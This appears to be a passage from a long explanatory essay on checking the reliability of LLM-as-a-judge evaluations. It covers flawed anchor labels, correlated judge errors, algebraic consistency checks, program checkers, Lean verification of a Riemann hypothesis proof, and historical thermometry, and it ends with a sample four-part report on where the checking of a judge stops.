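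Because of these failures, Fiedler advises researchers to report whether they corrected the scores and by which method, how many anchors they used, and whether systems shared them. They should also report confidence intervals, which sources of randomness the intervals cover, and the judge's two label accuracies and strength. If they are comparing systems, they should report how much the judge's strength differs between them. If those figures look bad, researchers should make a weaker claim, not choose whichever method gives the result they like best.

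### When the trusted labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the anchor labels as correct, so buying more labels can't remove a mistake that the labelling process keeps making. If the experts wrongly reject 10% of good outputs, a system with 60% good outputs will score 54%, however many outputs they label. The experts will also underrate the judge. If its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, a judge that rejects 60% of bad outputs will seem to reject only 53%, because some of the "bad" outputs that it passed were good.

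Automatic tests can have the same fault. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, uses tests to decide whether a model's code works. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems in training. If tests reject 10% of correct solutions, a perfect programmer scores only 90%.

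Anchors labelled by another model are even riskier, because that model's mistakes may match the judge's. If a copy of the judge labelled the anchor set, the judge would appear to be 100% accurate and every method would return the uncorrected 70%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges a milder version of this problem. Human experts scored 15 of its 54 reference items on code quality, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so most of the paper's agreement figures measure agreement with a model.

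Experts' careless mistakes are easier to deal with. Suppose 60% of outputs are good, and each expert independently mislabels 10% of the good outputs and 10% of the bad ones. Single labels then give an estimate of 58% on average, and the majority of three labels gives 59.4%. But labelling each output three times means a fixed number of labels covers only a third as many outputs. With 300 labels, the typical total error is 3.5 points for labelling 300 different outputs and 4.9 points for labelling 100 outputs three times. With 3,000 labels, repeated labelling is more accurate, with an error of 1.7 points compared with 2.2 for single labels.

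Double-labelling a few outputs is worthwhile in any case, because it shows how often the experts disagree, which in this example would be on 18% of outputs. If the user assumes that the experts' errors are independent and equally common on both labels, 18% disagreement implies the 10% error rate, and the pass-rate formula corrects 58% to 60%. As with model judges, shared misconceptions would make the experts look more accurate than they are.

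Sometimes experts disagree because more than one label is defensible. If 50 of 100 outputs clearly pass, 30 clearly fail and 20 could reasonably go either way, the true share of good outputs is anywhere from 50% to 70%, depending on how the experts label those 20. If the experts fail all 20 and the judge passes them all, the judge's agreement rate drops by 20 points, even though all 20 of its decisions were defensible.

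More labels would narrow the confidence interval around whichever convention the experts happened to follow. The user could instead ask the experts to mark every label they would accept, then report the range. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) deals with this situation, and one of its measures compares the whole distribution of human ratings with the judge's instead of reducing the human ratings to one correct label.

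In some fields, experts find it easier to say that two items have the same label than to say what the label is. *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2021) applies this to malicious software, which analysts sort into families. If five files belong to one family and a classifier assigns three of them to one family and two to another, at least two of its labels are wrong. Adding up these minimum errors across all the groups gives an upper limit on accuracy. If they total 150 among 1,000 files, accuracy is at most 85%. It may be lower, because the method only counts errors that split a group, and a classifier that put every file in the same family would never split one.

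The method also allows for mistakes in the anchors. Each wrongly grouped file can change the limit by at most one file, so allowing for 20 of them raises the limit from 85% to 87%. The new limit holds only if no more than 20 files are wrongly grouped, and Joyce and colleagues expect choosing this number to take some guesswork.

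## Deciding where the checking can stop

Even an anchor set depends on experts who may be wrong. A user could hire more experts to check them, but those experts may be wrong too. Corrada-Emmanuel claims that algebra makes this validation chain finite, but whether that is true depends on which part of his work he means. The counting axioms are arithmetic and hold however the judges behave. The three-judge formula also relies on a model of how judges err. NTQR is software, which can have faults even if its equations are right.

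### What the algebra settles

The claim holds for consistency. Anyone can check a claimed evaluation of one judge with a subtraction on each side of an equation, and a second validator would add nothing. Judge 1's four passes and six fails leave 35 possible evaluations, each of which is true under at least one answer key. Any further check that used only those counts and rejected one of the 35 would reject the true evaluation under some key.

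The argument depends on the tally being correct and on each item having exactly one correct label. Both are facts about the test, and a user who doubts the tally can recount it.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that having a complete set of axioms "terminates evaluation chains", and offered their alarm as a demonstration. But they also wrote in the same paper that supervision is always necessary. The axioms settle whether an evaluation fits the responses, but they still leave the user with 35 evaluations and no way to tell which is true.

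### Settings, and settings fixed at zero

For accuracy estimates, Corrada-Emmanuel's case rests on his objection to methods with settings for the judges' likely error rates, and the objection is a good one. Suppose a judge passes 620 of 1,000 outputs, and a method estimates the number of good outputs from an assumed accuracy:

| Assumed accuracy on both labels | Estimated number of good outputs |
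|---|---|
| 70% | 800 |
| 80% | 700 |
| 90% | 650 |

All three results satisfy the counting axiom, so the responses can't show which setting is right. Someone who wants the system to look good can pick 70%. Taking the setting from an earlier test requires an argument that the two tests are similar, and that argument needs checking too.

Bayesian methods are usually less rigid than this. Their settings describe which error rates are likely, and these settings matter less as responses accumulate, except on questions that no number of responses can resolve. The three-judge formula has no settings to adjust, so two people who apply it to the same responses get the same two solutions.

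However, the formula has no adjustable settings only because it assumes in advance that the judges' errors are uncorrelated. As Corrada-Emmanuel notes, three judges have eight possible error correlations: one for each pair on each label, and one for the whole trio on each label. Together with the prevalence and the six accuracies, that makes 15 unknowns, but the responses supply only seven free numbers. Setting all eight correlations to zero leaves seven unknowns, which makes the formula solvable.

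Those eight zeros don't come from the responses. By Corrada-Emmanuel's criterion, a chain is endless whenever the evaluator encodes information from anywhere else, so his formula belongs with the methods he criticises. Changing the zeros can also matter as much as changing any other setting. In the earlier 8,000-item test, setting one pair's error correlation to 0.07 instead of zero changes the three judges' estimates from 90%, 90% and 72.5% to 80% each.

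The formula's warning about correlated errors almost always appears, so it is little help here. Corrada-Emmanuel writes in the supplement to his 2024 paper that "nothing in the theory" can guarantee the method will work, and that users have to establish how robust it is each time. In his census experiments, he confirmed that the judges were nearly independent by computing their error correlations from the true labels, which a user without an answer key can't do. Over 4,000 tests, the correlations were around 0.01, compared with 0.24 for two judges who are right 60% of the time and always err together.

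An anchor set would make this possible. Suppose two judges each wrongly fail 20% of good outputs, and the user has 100 outputs that experts have labelled good. If the judges' errors are independent, both judges will fail about four of the same outputs. With an error correlation of 0.08, they will both fail about 12, a noticeable difference. But the same 100 labels also measure each judge's accuracy on good outputs directly, to within about eight points. The formula is then useful mainly for later items, and only on the further assumption that the correlations stay low.

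The chain behind an accuracy estimate is finite only if the judges' errors really were independent. Corrada-Emmanuel doesn't claim that the chain ends for soundness. His 2023 paper says that soundness requires either the answer key or an outside signal that the people running the system treat as authoritative. In 2025, he went further and called infinite chains "inevitable" when nobody knows the right answers and the user doesn't want to trust the experts. He offered logic as a way to lessen the problem, which describes the method much better than his 2024 statement that it can end the chain after one step.

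### Checking each output of a program

The software is a separate source of doubt and may itself need checking. NTQR's page on formal verification says there is "nothing unfinished" about it for two labels, but further down says that verification of group evaluations is "under construction right now". A single answer key worked out by hand also refutes the 46% alarm setting published for MT-Bench.

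Finding that mistake took far less work than the search that produced it. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this kind of shortcut into a general method in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). A second program, the checker, tests each output of the first program, which avoids having to prove the first program right on every input. The checker may also run the first program on other inputs. It must almost always accept if the first program is right on all inputs, and almost always reject if the output being tested is wrong, however well the first program does on other inputs.

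They also wanted the checker to run substantially faster than the program it checks, not counting the time the program spends on the extra questions. A checker that fast can't solve the problem again, so it can't repeat the program's mistake by following the same steps.

In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a good example of an answer that takes less work to check than to produce. Multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers) with 1,000 rows each takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. To check a claimed product C of matrices A and B, his method compares A × (B × r) with C × r, where r is a random column of zeros and ones. This takes about three million multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so 20 random columns would all miss the error less than once in a million tries. Checking all 20 takes about 6% as many multiplications as computing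 the product.

The checker may have a bug too, but it is short enough for a person to read. The main obstacle to using the method on model judges is that it needs an exact relation between a right answer and something easier to compute. Such a relation exists for matrix products, but nobody has found one for essay quality. De Wynter's No-Data Algorithm also puts random challenges to a judge, but no theorem connects passing them with giving the right label.

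### Trusting a small kernel

Proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs, reduce the amount of software that people have to trust. Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a computer checks everything in a formal proof, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, a small component called the kernel does this checking. The person or language model that wrote the proof can be completely unreliable, because the kernel should reject any invalid step.

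On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had made it with the company's model Claude, and it contained 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read all of that in a day, but the next day Lean's users certified the proof as correct. The certificate, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers four questions:

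| Question | How the community answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove the intended statement? | Two independent tools matched its theorem to the statement in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's own kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |
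| Is the statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had read it carefully |

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that on the first day all 175,187 files had compiled and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker called nanoda had accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. Lean's own kernel had approved the files one by one but was still checking the exported proof. Older versions of two other checkers had returned no verdict because they couldn't handle one kind of definition in the proof.

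Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose model had helped to find the proof. That would be a serious weakness if readers had to trust the results, but he published the files and commands, and anyone with a large enough computer can run the fastest check in under four minutes.

People use several checkers in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. This again assumes that the checkers' errors are independent. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people found a cluster of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner responded by creating con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. It comes with its own proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. Some program had to check that proof as well, and the guarantee depends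 on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The checking still ends with something people take on trust, but mathematicians have examined set theory for over a century.

None of these programs can do the reading in the last row of the table. For example, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the Lean version is false, because a, b and c can all be zero. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

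The kernel would at least reject any proof of that statement. It gives no protection against a true statement that isn't the advertised one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of those the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI hadn't said that it did.)

For the Riemann hypothesis, there was little to read. Mathlib's definition says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers. Alpöge's release also included proofs of theorems about a related family of functions, with statements written for the release. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, all the statements together take twenty-odd lines, and two of them depend on a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros that lie elsewhere.

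Other statements are much longer. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena reports meeting nobody who claims to have checked all of these definitions carefully, and treats the system's success in proving the statement as the best evidence that the statement is right.

A proof checker could help evaluate judges. "No answer key lets both judges reach 70%" is a finite statement about whole numbers, so the checker could certify it and remove most of the doubt about the alarm's software. But someone would still have to read the company's definition of a pass and decide whether it describes the answers the company wants.

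Even in mathematics, some people don't treat a certificate as the final check. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

### Thermometers without a true temperature

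In the 1840s, physicists had no answer key for temperature. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms, and testing that requires a thermometer one already trusts. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how the French physicist Victor Regnault got around this problem.

Without assuming any law of expansion, Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied details that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where he had calibrated them, but differed by several degrees near 300 °C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed much more closely, so he preferred air.

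Regnault's test does need one assumption, that a body can't have two temperatures at once, much as the consistency alarm assumes that each item has only one correct label. Like the alarm, the test can only show that something is wrong. Regnault knew that air thermometers might all be wrong in the same way. Confidence in them grew later, when William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined temperature without reference to any particular substance, and experiments showed that air thermometers came close to his scale.

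Swapping the order of two answers tests a model judge in the same way and has the same limit. In customer service, a record of which customers came back with the same complaint might serve as something like Kelvin's independent standard.

### Endless, circular or taken on trust

The problem of checking the checker is ancient. Sextus Empiricus, writing around the year 200, recorded an argument that later writers credited to the sceptic Agrippa. Whenever someone gives a reason for a belief, a critic can ask for a reason to accept that reason. The answers must go on forever, return to something already said, or stop at something the speaker takes for granted.

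Corrada-Emmanuel's nest of brackets with no outermost pair describes checking that never ends. A panel that grades its own members by majority vote is circular. Checking can stop at the counting axioms, Lean's kernel or an anchor set. The sceptic is right that each leaves something unproved, but they require very different amounts of trust. Using the axioms requires confidence in counting. Accepting the Riemann proof requires confidence in a logical system, some software and a short statement. Relying on an anchor set requires trusting experts on every item in it.

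A circular check can still provide evidence if it is possible to fail. Regnault compared thermometers with other thermometers, but his test could have counted against any of them, and it did count against mercury thermometers. Majority voting can never fail the counting checks, so passing them is no evidence in its favour.

It is reasonable to stop checking when no likely result of the next check would change the decision. The company that required 70% accuracy from both judges in the ten-item table knows that at least one falls short. If it planned to use both or neither, it doesn't need to find out which. It is also reasonable to stop when the next check would add little because it is less reliable than the thing it checks, such as asking another language model to confirm a subtraction.

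Whoever stops should say where. A report on a judge can do this with four entries, filled in here for Mistral and GPT-4-Turbo as graders of PaLM 2's arithmetic, with an invented sample:

- What the responses prove: the two graders disagreed on 209 of 281 solutions, so they made at least 209 errors between them. No answer key would put both of them above 27% on both labels.
- What the evaluation assumes: every solution is either right or wrong, and the tally of marks is correct. If the report also gives accuracies from the three-judge formula, it assumes that the graders' errors were independent.
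- What someone sampled: a person checked 40 randomly chosen solutions with a calculator and found 34 bad ones. That puts the share of bad solutions at 85%, give or take about ten points.
- Who answers for the rest: a named person decided whether to use these graders, and will have them checked again if the models or the problems change.
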